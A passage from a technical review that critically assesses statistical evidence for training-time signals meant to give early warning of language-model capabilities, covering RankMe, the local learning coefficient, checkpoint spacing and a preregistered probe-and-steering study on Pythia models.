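The surest way to rule out this rival explanation is to keep the learning rate constant. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) does this because checkpoints at different points on a decaying schedule are not directly comparable, and it accepts a higher loss as a result. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise. After a warm-up, the main run continues at a constant rate, and when the developers need a finished model, they branch off a copy and lower only that copy's rate to zero. Researchers could then compare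 a monitor's readings along the main run at a single learning rate.

### Controlling for step size

If the schedule has already varied, a partial correlation can test whether the score adds anything. Liu and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.692 between the score and growth after controlling for the learning rate and the size of the update. With six degrees of freedom, this falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from no extra association to a very strong one.

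Even if 0.692 were exactly right, the score would add little to the prediction. The size of the update alone explains 80% of the variance in growth, so the controls leave at most 20%. The score would explain 48% of that remainder, which is at most about a tenth of the total variance.

The published correlations don't determine the partial correlation between the score and final separation, controlling for the learning rate. Final separation correlates with the score at 0.640 and with the learning rate at 0.984, so the correlation between the score and the learning rate must be between about 0.49 and 0.77. The partial correlation would be zero if that value were about 0.65, positive if it were lower, and negative if it were higher.

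Imperfect controls can also make a measure appear to add information beyond others when it doesn't. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that the false positive rate for such claims sometimes approached 100% when the controls were only moderately reliable and the samples were large. The learning rate is known exactly, but its effect on separation may not be linear, and the size of the update at one checkpoint may be a noisy estimate of update size over the next 200 steps. If so, some of the 0.692 could be an effect of step size that the controls missed.

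### Predicting a left-out checkpoint

Better predictions might also show that a monitor is useful. In leave-one-checkpoint-out testing, a researcher fits a model on nine checkpoints, predicts the tenth and repeats this until every checkpoint has been left out once. Liu and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting. They chose the amount of shrinkage without using the left-out checkpoint.

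Adding the score to the simpler features reduced the average error in predicting growth by 14.5%. The 95% resampling interval runs from a 3.3% increase in error to a 30.7% reduction, and a sign-flip test gives p = 0.143. The interval and p-value probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the ten checkpoints as independent. Predicting checkpoints within this run is also easier than forecasting a new run. The model that predicts step 2,500 is fitted to data that includes steps 2,000 and 3,000, so it mostly has to interpolate.

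Leave-one-out testing also shifts the training average away from the left-out value, a defect that Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) analyse in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. With ten checkpoints, if the left-out value is 9 units above the overall average, the average of the other nine is 1 unit below it. A baseline that always predicts the training average therefore misses by 10 units instead of 9, which makes any model compared with it look better. Ridge regression has a milder form of the problem because shrinkage pulls its predictions towards the same average. In simulations by Austin and colleagues with random data, a similarly shrunken classifier averaged 0.23 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

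This doesn't explain the 14.5%, which comes from comparing two ridge models with the same defect. But leave-one-out testing tends to favour weaker shrinkage, which is risky with only nine checkpoints to fit.

### Predicting a held-out run

A harder test is to predict a run that was not used to fit the model. Liu and colleagues had three runs with different seeds and ten checkpoints each. They fitted the model on two runs and predicted the third, rotating through all three. The comparison model had six features, including the learning rate, the size of the update and the current training loss. The table shows how much adding the score reduced the average error, so negative values mean the score made predictions worse.

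| Outcome | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | −4.1% | −11.9% to −0.6% | 0.25 |
| Separation of weights | −3.4% | −7.1% to 3.5% | 0.75 |
| Separation of updates | 4.0% | −0.8% to 7.8% | 0.50 |
| Disagreement on tokens | 6.3% | −0.9% to 14.4% | 0.50 |

Two outcomes improved and two got worse, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the score has no consistent advantage. Early growth here covers only the first 20 steps, so the first row doesn't directly contradict the 14.5% improvement within one run. They acknowledge that they refined the analysis after collecting some of the data.

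All four p-values are multiples of 0.25 because a sign-flip test on three runs can't produce any other values. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The test calculates how much adding the score changes the error in each independent run, then averages the changes. If the score makes no difference, each change could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore recalculates the average for every combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

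Suppose the error falls by 3, 2 and 1 units in three runs. There are 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. The total is 6 when all three are positive and −6 when all are negative, and every other combination gives a total closer to zero. The p-value is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, and larger improvements would not lower it. In general, the smallest two-sided p-value for q runs is

2 / 2^q = 1 / 2^(q−1)

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 for five runs and 0.031 for six, so, as Cai and colleagues note, a test at the 5% level needs at least six runs. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) describes the same limit for sign-flip tests in general.

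For early growth, adding the score increased the error in all three runs, which counts against the score. The p-value is 0.25, the lowest that three runs can give. The interval for this row excludes zero, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Resampling three runs has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of drawing any given run all three times. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end of the interval, so the interval runs from the worst run to the best. It therefore excludes zero whenever the error changes in the same direction in all three runs, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

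The earlier test on ten checkpoints treated each checkpoint as an independent case, which gave 1,024 combinations and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.002. Cai and colleagues suggest grouping consecutive observations into blocks when the dependence between them is weak. Using five blocks of two checkpoints would raise the smallest possible p-value to 0.0625.

### How many observations eight checkpoints are worth

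Another way to allow for dependence is to estimate how many independent observations would be as informative as the checkpoints. This number is the effective sample size. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the simplest formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett:

N = n × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

Here n is the number of checkpoints, and r₁ and r₂ are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series, which measure how closely each value resembles the one before it. A lag-one autocorrelation is the sum of the products of each value's deviation from the mean and the next value's deviation, divided by the sum of squared deviations. Researchers then use N in place of n in the usual t test, as *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* does.

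In the invented run, the products add up to 237.25 for the signal and the squares to 382, so r₁ is 0.621. For the score, the figures are 655.25 and 1,058, so r₂ is 0.619. The formula gives

N = 8 × (1 − 0.385) / (1 + 0.385) ≈ 3.6

The correlation is still 0.991, but t falls from 18.1 to about 9.2, with only 1.6 degrees of freedom. The p-value rises from about 2 in a million to about 2 in 100.

The correction can work well on long records. Afyouni and colleagues correlated activity in one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's, so no real link was possible. About 35% of the regions were significant under the ordinary test, compared with 2.6% under a more elaborate version of the correction.

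The formula is unreliable with eight checkpoints because it needs the true autocorrelations, which are hard to estimate from so few points. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, give the approximate bias of the usual estimate of φ, the lag-one autocorrelation, as −(1 + 4φ)/n. If φ is 0.9 and n is 8, the estimate will average about 0.33. For two such series, the formula would give about 6.5 effective observations using that estimate, but only 0.84 using the true φ. Krone and colleagues found that every estimator they tried performed poorly with ten observations, and they cite a recommended minimum of 50.

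The formula also assumes that both series are stationary, but the invented run has a strong trend. The checkpoint numbers 1 to 8 form a straight line, yet their estimated autocorrelation is only 0.625. The formula would therefore count two such lines as 3.5 independent observations, even though the first two values of each line determine the rest. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) suggests thinking of a highly persistent series as a single observation, from which a correlation can't be estimated.

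*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) presents a test that doesn't require estimating autocorrelation. The test removes r points from each end of one series, slides what remains along the other, and counts the positions where the correlation is at least as strong as at the original position. Dividing that count by r + 1 gives a number that works like a p-value. To reach 0.05, r must be at least 19, so each series needs at least 38 points in addition to those used in each correlation. With eight checkpoints and r = 2, the smallest possible result is 0.33.

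The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.984 between the learning rate and final separation. The learning rate's lag-one autocorrelation over the ten checkpoints is 0.72. If the separation is equally persistent, the formula gives an effective sample size of 3.2, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.99 to be significant. The case for the learning rate therefore depends more on the optimizer's equations and the pattern across the three seeds than on this correlation.

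### Separating the score from the schedule

The experiments with paired copies are much stronger evidence than the predictions. Both copies start from the same checkpoint and use the same batches and learning rate, so the tiny alteration must cause any difference between them. The difference between sensitive and insensitive checkpoints is large and recurs in all three seeds. Liu and colleagues can therefore conclude that training amplifies small disturbances far more at some checkpoints than at others, and that average loss can fail to show this.

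But the pairing holds conditions equal only between two copies of the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that steps 2,000 and 4,000 still differ in learning rate, stage of training and optimizer state. The paired copies therefore show that sensitivity varies, but not that the score detects anything beyond the schedule.

One of their comparisons holds the schedule fixed. At each of the ten steps, they compared two runs with different seeds, nearly equal learning rates and similar losses, choosing the pair with the largest difference in score. The median separation was only 0.003 higher in the higher-scoring runs, and their copies disagreed on slightly fewer tokens. Separation within the main run ranged from 0.039 to 0.960, so a higher score made almost no difference when the learning rates were nearly equal. The comparison is not conclusive because all ten pairs come from the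 same three runs and the score also varies with the batch used to calculate it.

The best evidence for the score comes from using it to time an intervention. Liu and colleagues damped the optimizer's steps during the periods with the highest scores, which reduced the average separation from 0.514 to 0.227. When they instead chose the periods by the size of the update, which follows the learning rate closely, the same amount of damping reduced it to 0.245. Validation loss was also lower when they used the score, at 4.030 against 4.088. This suggests that the score contains some information beyond step size, but each schedule had only one training run, so the differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

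A more direct test would swap the learning rates, continuing paired copies from step 4,000 at the rate used at step 2,000, and paired copies from step 2,000 at the rate used at step 4,000. If the separation depended on the learning rate, the schedule would explain most of the contrast. If it depended on the checkpoint instead, something in the weights or the optimizer's running averages would be responsible, and the score could be useful for detecting it.

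## When the signal comes first: representation rank before task accuracy

The usual evidence that a monitor gives early warning is a record of when the signal changed and when the model learned the task. This is weaker than precedence in Granger's sense. Billa recorded both times for eight tasks and found that RankMe changed before small transformers learned the hard ones. But that change comes so early in training that, like the end of the warm-up, it would precede the learning of hard tasks even if the two were unrelated.

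### Counting the dimensions in use

To calculate RankMe, run a set of examples through the model and put their activations in a table with one row per example. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits the table into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, σ, which is large if the activations extend far in that direction. Divide each singular value by the total to get its share, p. Then

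RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

If four directions have equal singular values, each value is 0.25 of their sum and RankMe is 4. If only one singular value is nonzero, RankMe is 1. For singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and RankMe is about 3.0.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed the measure for comparing image models when no labels are available for testing. Across their 110 models, a high rank was necessary for good performance but didn't guarantee it, and they advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method. They compared finished models, so their results don't show whether a change in RankMe during a run predicts a later change in task accuracy.

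### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked RankMe during the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using last-layer activations at the final token of each of 15,000 web texts. They found three phases. RankMe collapsed during the learning-rate warm-up, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as the activations concentrated along their main directions. In the larger OLMo-2 model, there were further rises and falls late in training.

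Their values are not comparable with Billa's because they apply the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. In the example above, using the squares (36, 4, 1 and 1) reduces RankMe from 3.0 to 1.7.

Different abilities improved in different phases. The models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data most closely near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mainly during the final compression, while accuracy on science questions rose in both phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", and they could not repeat the training with other seeds.

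They also reproduced the phases in a simple linear classifier trained with a cross-entropy loss, with some classes much more common than others and fewer dimensions than classes. Removing any one of these conditions eliminated the final compression. Nearly all language models meet all three, so we should expect the same broad sequence whichever capabilities a model acquires.

### A perfect score on hard tasks

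Billa trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Four tasks were easy (copying, reversing, comparing two numbers and finding the parity of a string of bits) and four were hard (addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication). This gives 144 combinations of task, level and model, but Billa counts only about 48 as independent, because the three levels of a task tend to develop together. The true number may be lower still, since each model learned all eight tasks in the same run.

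For each task, Billa calculated RankMe from the final layer's activations on examples of that task. The characteristic transition is the point in the first 10,000 steps where RankMe is lowest. RankMe counts as a precursor if this minimum comes before accuracy passes the 50% threshold for acquisition.

At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe was a precursor for 100% of the hard tasks. Another table in the paper gives 89% for the medium and large models. Repeating the training with three seeds gave the same order in all 54 cases.

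### What a fixed date would score

Representation rank collapses between about step 200 and step 1,000 for every task. The obvious baseline for comparison is therefore a fixed training step, such as step 1,000, chosen without looking at the model.

The first version of *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* gives enough dates to try this. It covers five model sizes and dates acquisition to when accuracy rises above 10% and stays there for five checkpoints. The table shows the step at which each model acquired the hard tasks at the middle level.

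| Task | 405,000 weights | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Sorting | 9,000 | 7,500 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Multiplication | 19,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

Step 1,000 comes before all 20 acquisitions, so it also scores 100%, as would any other step before 2,500. The higher threshold of 50% wouldn't change this, because it moves acquisition later.

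The score is almost guaranteed by definition. The first version describes hard tasks as those that need more than 1,000 steps, so a collapse that is over by step 1,000 must precede all of them. The search window covers the first 10,000 steps, and every series has a lowest point somewhere in that window, so a capability acquired later will always have a "precursor", even if the signal is pure noise. All five multiplication dates in the table are after step 10,000.

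Another check is to mismatch the dates, for example by pairing the collapse for sorting in one model with the acquisition of multiplication in another. If each collapse were specific to its capability, mismatching should lower the score. Here the score would stay at 100%, because every collapse comes before every hard acquisition. For the same reason, repeating the runs with new seeds doesn't help.

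A precursor could still be useful if its lead were consistent, but the leads in the table range from at least 1,500 steps to as many as 21,800, assuming the collapse happens between steps 200 and 1,000. Nearly all of that variation comes from when the model learns the task, which is what a developer would want to forecast.

Detection is also delayed in practice, because a developer cannot recognize a minimum until the signal has risen again. If the developer waited for all of the first 10,000 steps before picking the minimum, 15 of the 20 acquisitions in the table would already have happened. The developer could probably identify the collapse much sooner, but would need a rule for doing so.

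### Ordering the tasks

The depth of the collapse might be more informative than its timing, because it differs between tasks. In the first version, the minimum averages 2.1 for modular arithmetic, 3.9 for addition, 5.3 for multiplication and 6.2 for sorting. Billa tested whether these minimums predict the order in which a model learns the tasks by checking the predicted order for pairs of tasks.

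The order was right 93% of the time for pairs with one easy and one hard task, but only about half the time for pairs within the same class. The first result adds little, because a developer who knows which tasks are easy can already put them first. Billa makes the same point in the first version.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also treats the order in which tasks are learned as more important than how suddenly each one appears. For a safety monitor, the order within a class matters most. A developer doesn't need a signal to know that a model will learn to copy before it learns to find security flaws, but might want to know which of two difficult skills it will learn first.

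The order in which models learn tasks can also change with model size. In the table, the smallest model learned addition before modular arithmetic, while the other four learned modular arithmetic first. The minimum for modular arithmetic stayed close to 2 at every size, well below the average for addition. A ranking based on these minimums would therefore probably be the same for every model, and so wrong for at least one. Across the pairs that switched order between sizes, RankMe predicted the direction of the switch only 26% of the time in the first version.

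An event that occurs at nearly the same point in every training run also cannot explain differences between runs of the same model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that capabilities appear abruptly, at points that depend heavily on a model's starting weights. If a model learns a skill at step 20,000 with one seed and at step 40,000 with another, a collapse before step 1,000 in both runs does not predict the difference.

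### The 49,000-step lead in Pythia

Billa's longest lead comes from Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, where RankMe collapses about 49,000 steps before acquisition. The collapse happens at step 32, so the lead is almost equal to the acquisition step and is less useful as a warning than its length suggests. Measuring from step 1 would also give a lead of about 49,000 steps, and measuring from step 1,000 would give about 48,000.

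The lead would be longer for any capability that this model acquired later, so a long lead here is not evidence of a better monitor. At step 32, the developer would have learned only that training had started normally.

The first version of the paper examined the same model later in training, around a known jump in arithmetic ability at about step 65,000. RankMe fell steadily between steps 50,000 and 80,000 on all seven sets of test prompts, including the arithmetic ones, with no unusual change near the jump. This is a more relevant test than the 49,000-step lead because it checks whether the signal changes close to when the capability does. The test was limited to 17 checkpoints, but it doesn't support RankMe as a warning of that jump.

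### Difficulty, capacity and probes

Billa explains the pattern by how difficult a task is relative to the model's capacity. All the representations collapse early in training and then recover. A model learns easy tasks during this reorganization, so the internal and behavioural changes coincide. It needs further training to learn hard tasks, which leaves a visible gap between the two changes. On this account, a larger model may show no gap on a task that would produce one in a smaller model.

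This could be right, and the collapse might even be a necessary step towards learning the hard tasks. But the same gaps would appear if the collapse were just an early side effect of training. Billa acknowledges that the signal does not predict when a capability will arrive. Nor does it predict whether one will arrive, because the collapse happens for every task. In the first version, all 24 combinations of task and level eventually passed the threshold in all five models, so there were no failures to compare with the successes.

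Billa found that linear probes could read task-relevant information from a model's activations before the model could use it in its answers. This evidence is more specific because a probe tests for the content of a particular task, so the date when it first works could vary with the capability, unlike the date of a general collapse. Probes still need the same fixed-date comparison, since Xun's probe already worked at step 1,000 in every model. A developer also has to know which task to probe for.

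Interventions could test whether the collapse is a necessary step or a side effect. The first version proposed freezing some layers during the collapse to see whether the timing of acquisition changed, but when Billa later tried a freezing experiment, the result did not replicate. Another option is to lengthen the warm-up. If this shifted the collapse by several thousand steps but didn't change when acquisition happened, the collapse would be unlikely to be the cause.

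In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, copying learned attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, into an earlier checkpoint produced the capability before it would have appeared naturally. Experiments like this might provide stronger evidence because they support a causal link between the capability and a specific part of the model. However, the patterns and the capability usually appear together, so monitoring the patterns might give little warning.

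### How the definition changed between versions

The two versions of Billa's paper report different precursor rates partly because they define precedence differently. The first version correlates changes in RankMe with changes in accuracy, shifting one series by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction. RankMe counts as a precursor if the correlation is strongest when its changes come first and the absolute value of r exceeds 0.3. In the later version, RankMe only has to reach its minimum before acquisition.

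| Model in the first version | Precursor rate, all tasks | Precursor rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 weights | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25 million | 25% | 75% |

The earlier definition is more demanding because it requires the two series to move in a related way at a particular delay. Shared trends can still affect it, as the correlations between changes in the fine-tuning runs showed, but a fixed date could not meet it. Under this definition, the median lead in the smallest model was about 700 steps. Under the later definition, that model's lead on multiplication would be at least 18,000 steps, because its representation rank collapsed by step 1,000 and it acquired the task at step 19,000.

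Billa also searched for other signals of this kind, but none of the 13 measures in the first version preceded acquisition in more than 69% of cases across all model sizes. One measure, the size of RankMe's recovery after the collapse, had a correlation of 0.74 with the date of acquisition. Billa attributes this to task difficulty, because RankMe has longer to recover when a task takes longer to learn.

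The first version found no consistent precursor for individual tasks in Pythia either. RankMe lagged behind behaviour in the 160M-parameter model and gave mixed results in the 410M one. Billa attributed this to the lack of clear boundaries between tasks in ordinary text, and concluded that the work was "not a prediction tool". The 49,000-step lead in the later version relies on the collapse at step 32, so it doesn't overturn that conclusion.

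### Why the local learning coefficient did not lead

Billa compared RankMe with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how many ways a model's weights can change without making its loss much worse. When ε is small, the nearby weight settings with a loss at most ε above the current one fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is only x², then y can change freely and the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides its area by √2, so λ is 0.5. A lower coefficient means the solution is simpler, in that it constrains the weights less.

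Real networks have far too many weights to measure the volume directly. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe the usual estimate in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The method takes random steps through the weights near a checkpoint, and the estimate is proportional to the average increase in loss. It assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. The true value for a transformer is unknown, though Wang and colleagues believe the estimates order different parts of a model correctly.

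Two papers gave good reasons to expect a useful signal. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divided training into stages at the turning points of the coefficient's curve and found that these stages matched major changes in structure and behaviour. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studied small networks that first memorize sums in modular arithmetic and only much later learn to solve new ones. The coefficient closely followed the loss on new sums, even though it was calculated from the training data alone. It peaked before the networks began to generalize and fell as they improved.

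In Billa's first version, however, the coefficient did not precede behaviour in any of the 24 combinations of task and level. It correlated most strongly with behaviour at zero delay in 23 of them, and behaviour came first in the other. The coefficient did track difficulty, as it was higher for harder tasks. Cullen and colleagues' networks had a single task, whereas in Billa's work one network was learning many at once. Billa suggests that the coefficient failed to lead because the shape of the loss reflected all of those tasks.

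The definition of precedence matters here too, because whether a signal leads or merely tracks depends on which feature of its curve counts as the event. In the later version, the coefficient peaks at about step 400 and then declines. That peak precedes every hard task in the table above, just as the RankMe minimum does, so the coefficient would also score 100% if the RankMe rule were applied to its peak.

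The peak in Cullen and colleagues' networks is more promising because it comes during the long delay before generalization, rather than at the start of training. But their curves average 100 seeds with the same settings, so they don't show whether a seed that peaks early also generalizes early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective. Researchers have matched its changes to known events after training, but have not yet used it to predict one.

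### Timing errors from checkpoint spacing

Precise timing matters when the lead is short. A checkpoint shows only that a change happened since the previous one. If the signal changed between steps a₁ and a₂, and the capability appeared between steps b₁ and b₂, the true lead could be anything from b₁ − a₂ to b₂ − a₁. The order is certain only if the two intervals don't overlap.

Billa's small models have a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000. In the first version, they learned to copy five tokens by step 200, about when RankMe collapsed. If RankMe is lowest at the step-200 checkpoint, its true minimum could be anywhere between steps 100 and 300, while the models learned the task between steps 100 and 200. The minimum could have come up to 100 steps before they learned the task or up to 200 steps after, so the checkpoints can't show which happened first.

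If checkpoints are evenly spaced and the true lead L is smaller than the spacing h, the chance that both events fall in the same gap is 1 − L/h. The table applies this formula to the median lead of 700 steps in Billa's smallest model.

| Steps between checkpoints | Chance of missing a 700-step lead |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 98% |

Billa's checkpoints come every 500 steps starting at step 10,000 and every 2,000 steps starting at step 50,000. A signal with a short lead could therefore seem to precede the early capabilities but coincide with the late ones. Pythia's 1,000-step spacing would also miss many leads this short, although it matters little for a lead of 49,000 steps.

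Using different checkpoints for the signal and the score can reverse their apparent order. Suppose a signal changes at step 12,000 and the capability appears at step 13,000. If researchers measure accuracy every 100 steps but the signal only every 5,000, they will date the signal's change to step 15,000 and conclude that it came second. If they instead measure the signal more often than accuracy, a signal that came second could appear to come first. This could affect Billa's comparison of different measures, because Billa skipped most checkpoints of the 85-million-weight model for the compute-intensive gradient measure.

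The threshold for acquisition can have a similar effect. If accuracy climbs from 10% at step 5,000 to 50% at step 9,000, a signal that changes at step 7,000 lags acquisition with a 10% threshold but leads it with a 50% threshold. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* considers two kinds of threshold, a fixed accuracy and a fraction of the model's best accuracy on the task. The second is unsuitable for a live warning because nobody knows the best accuracy until the run ends.

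## Fixing the analysis in advance: six Pythia models at eight checkpoints

RankMe's record as a precursor depended on which definition of precedence Billa used. When researchers choose definitions after seeing their data, readers can't tell how much the choice affected the result. One safeguard is to fix the analysis in advance, as Xun did for six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Xun set rules for every outcome, including an unclear one, which was the result for both main questions.

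### Reading, answering and steering

Xun asked whether a direction in a model's activations that reveals some information can also be used to control the model's answers. Testing this required three measurements at each checkpoint.

The first comes from a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations at one layer to predict which of two values a target variable has. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random example of one value above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

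The second uses only the model's output. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The answer score is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The AUROC of the answer score measures how well the output predicts the target variable.

The third is the effect of steering. Xun added a small vector to the activations in the probe's direction, let the model finish its calculation, and recorded the average change in the answer score, e. Almost any push changes the score a little, so the comparison is with pushes of the same size, at the same layer, in random directions:

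z = (e − mean effect of random pushes) / (standard deviation of those effects)

Suppose the probe's direction raises the answer score by 0.012, while random directions raise it by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004. Then z is 2.5. The study treats z values between −2 and 2 as no different from random.

### What the plan fixed

The models have between 160 million and 12 billion weights, and the checkpoints run from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks fall into four families. One tests the answer format alone, one adds distracting cues, one sets the answer against a habit the model has already learned, and one adds interference from a related but wrong pattern. This gives 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family, which Xun calls units.

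The plan has two main questions. The scale question is whether larger models reach the onset step earlier or later, measured by the slope of a regression of onset on the logarithm of model size. The time question is whether a milestone index rises or falls with the logarithm of the training step. Here each model gets its own slope, and the six results are combined by vote. A slope counts as outcome A if its 95% interval lies entirely below zero, outcome C if the interval lies entirely above zero, and "indeterminate" if the interval includes zero.

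Fixing the analysis in advance removes many of the choices that earlier sections showed to be important. The analyst can't pick the checkpoints that correlate best, drop an awkward model or task, or switch between steps and log steps. In the invented run, the choice of trend alone changed a correlation from 0 to 0.97. The plan also fixes the rule for choosing a layer, the random comparison and the thresholds. Under the plan, the analyst can't add seeds or change the grid after seeing the results, and can't call an indeterminate result a law.

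*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. A simulation ran 2,430 reasonable versions of one experiment on whether an initial number biases a language model's estimates. Depending on the version, the bias was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative.

A plan protects readers only if they can check when the researcher wrote it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration as a time-stamped entry on a public platform, followed by a report of any departures from it. Xun kept a log whose entries are linked by hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. The hashes make later tampering easier to detect but don't prove when the log began, and the log was due for release only with the final version of the paper. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026)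 has the same limitation and acknowledges that the only record of its freeze time is in a private repository.

Pythia's checkpoints had also been public for about three years, so anyone could have explored them before writing a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the paper's tests, about 73% of the settings that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. For a developmental monitor, the equivalent would be a blind test on new training runs.

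### Two indeterminate verdicts

The scale slope was +0.24, with an interval from −0.60 to +0.87. A secondary analysis with five models gave +0.32, with an interval from −0.12 to +1.18. These results are compatible with onset coming earlier, later, or at the same time in larger models.

On the time question, three models reached outcome A and three were indeterminate, so there was no majority. For one of the three that reached A, the model with 2.8 billion weights, the upper end of the interval was only 5.8 trillionths below zero. A gap that small has no practical meaning and may be a rounding error in a calculation whose exact answer is zero. It didn't matter here, because counting that model as indeterminate would have changed the vote from 3–3 to 2–4, which still isn't a majority for A. But if one more model had reached A, the overall verdict would have depended on this gap. Setting a minimum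 slope in advance would have prevented that.

The vote is also a weak way to combine results from the models. If the index really fell in all six models, and eight checkpoints were enough to detect the fall in each model half the time, a majority of at least four would reach outcome A in only 34% of such studies. A single analysis of all six slopes would have made better use of the data.

Xun also reports that 66 of 191 units (35%) developed backwards, meaning that their progress through the planned milestones had a negative rank correlation with checkpoint order. About half of the correlations would be negative if progress were random, so this is not evidence of a general decline. The number of cases is also unclear, because each unit belongs to a single checkpoint and the paper does not explain how it can have a correlation across checkpoints. The grid contains only 24 series, one for each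 combination of model and task.

Some backward development is probably real. The output's AUROC fell between the first two checkpoints in all four models with complete published series.

| Step | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.481 | 0.512 |
| 4,000 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.632 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
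| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a similar dip on a task where the correct next word is whichever of two names has appeared only once. Accuracy falls below chance at step 2,000 in the two smallest of these models and at step 1,000 in the 1B model. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, by teys7007, describes a separate run of the 160M model with a checkpoint every 50 steps through this period. Accuracy in that run was lowest at step 2,850, which would fall between two checkpoints on Xun's grid.

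### A probe at its ceiling

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards, and at least 0.982 on a second set of items. It was already too close to its maximum to rise before the capability did. Over the same checkpoints, the output's AUROC climbed from 0.534 to 0.968 in the 2.8B model, but the probe's AUROC varied too little to track that improvement. The training step tracks it better, with a rank correlation with the output's AUROC of 0.93 in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, 0.95 in the 12B model and 0.64 in the 1B model.

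The probe can't distinguish between models either. Its reading was nearly perfect in both the 1B model, whose output ended at an AUROC of 0.711, and the 2.8B model, whose output ended at 0.968. A developer looking at the probe at step 1,000 would have had no reason to expect different results from the two models.

The ceiling also explains one of the study's most consistent findings. In all 11 units where Xun could classify the order of events in this way, the probe could read the variable before steering had an effect. When a probe already worked at the first checkpoint, steering could not have had an earlier effect on this grid.

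Applying the probe to Pythia's step-0 checkpoint would show whether the probe's success depends on training, since the variable might be readable from the words of the prompt even in a randomly initialized network. *Learning to Read Out* checks for this by comparing its probes with one applied at step 0 and another that sees only the prompt's tokens.

The same study offers a partial explanation for the gap between the probe and the output. A model's last matrix of weights, which turns its internal state into logits, is still changing rapidly between about steps 512 and 1,600. At step 1,000, the 1B model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", but the same internal state favours "are" when the researchers substitute the matrix from the end of training. This can't explain the whole gap, because the 12B model's output was still only 0.662 at step 16,000.

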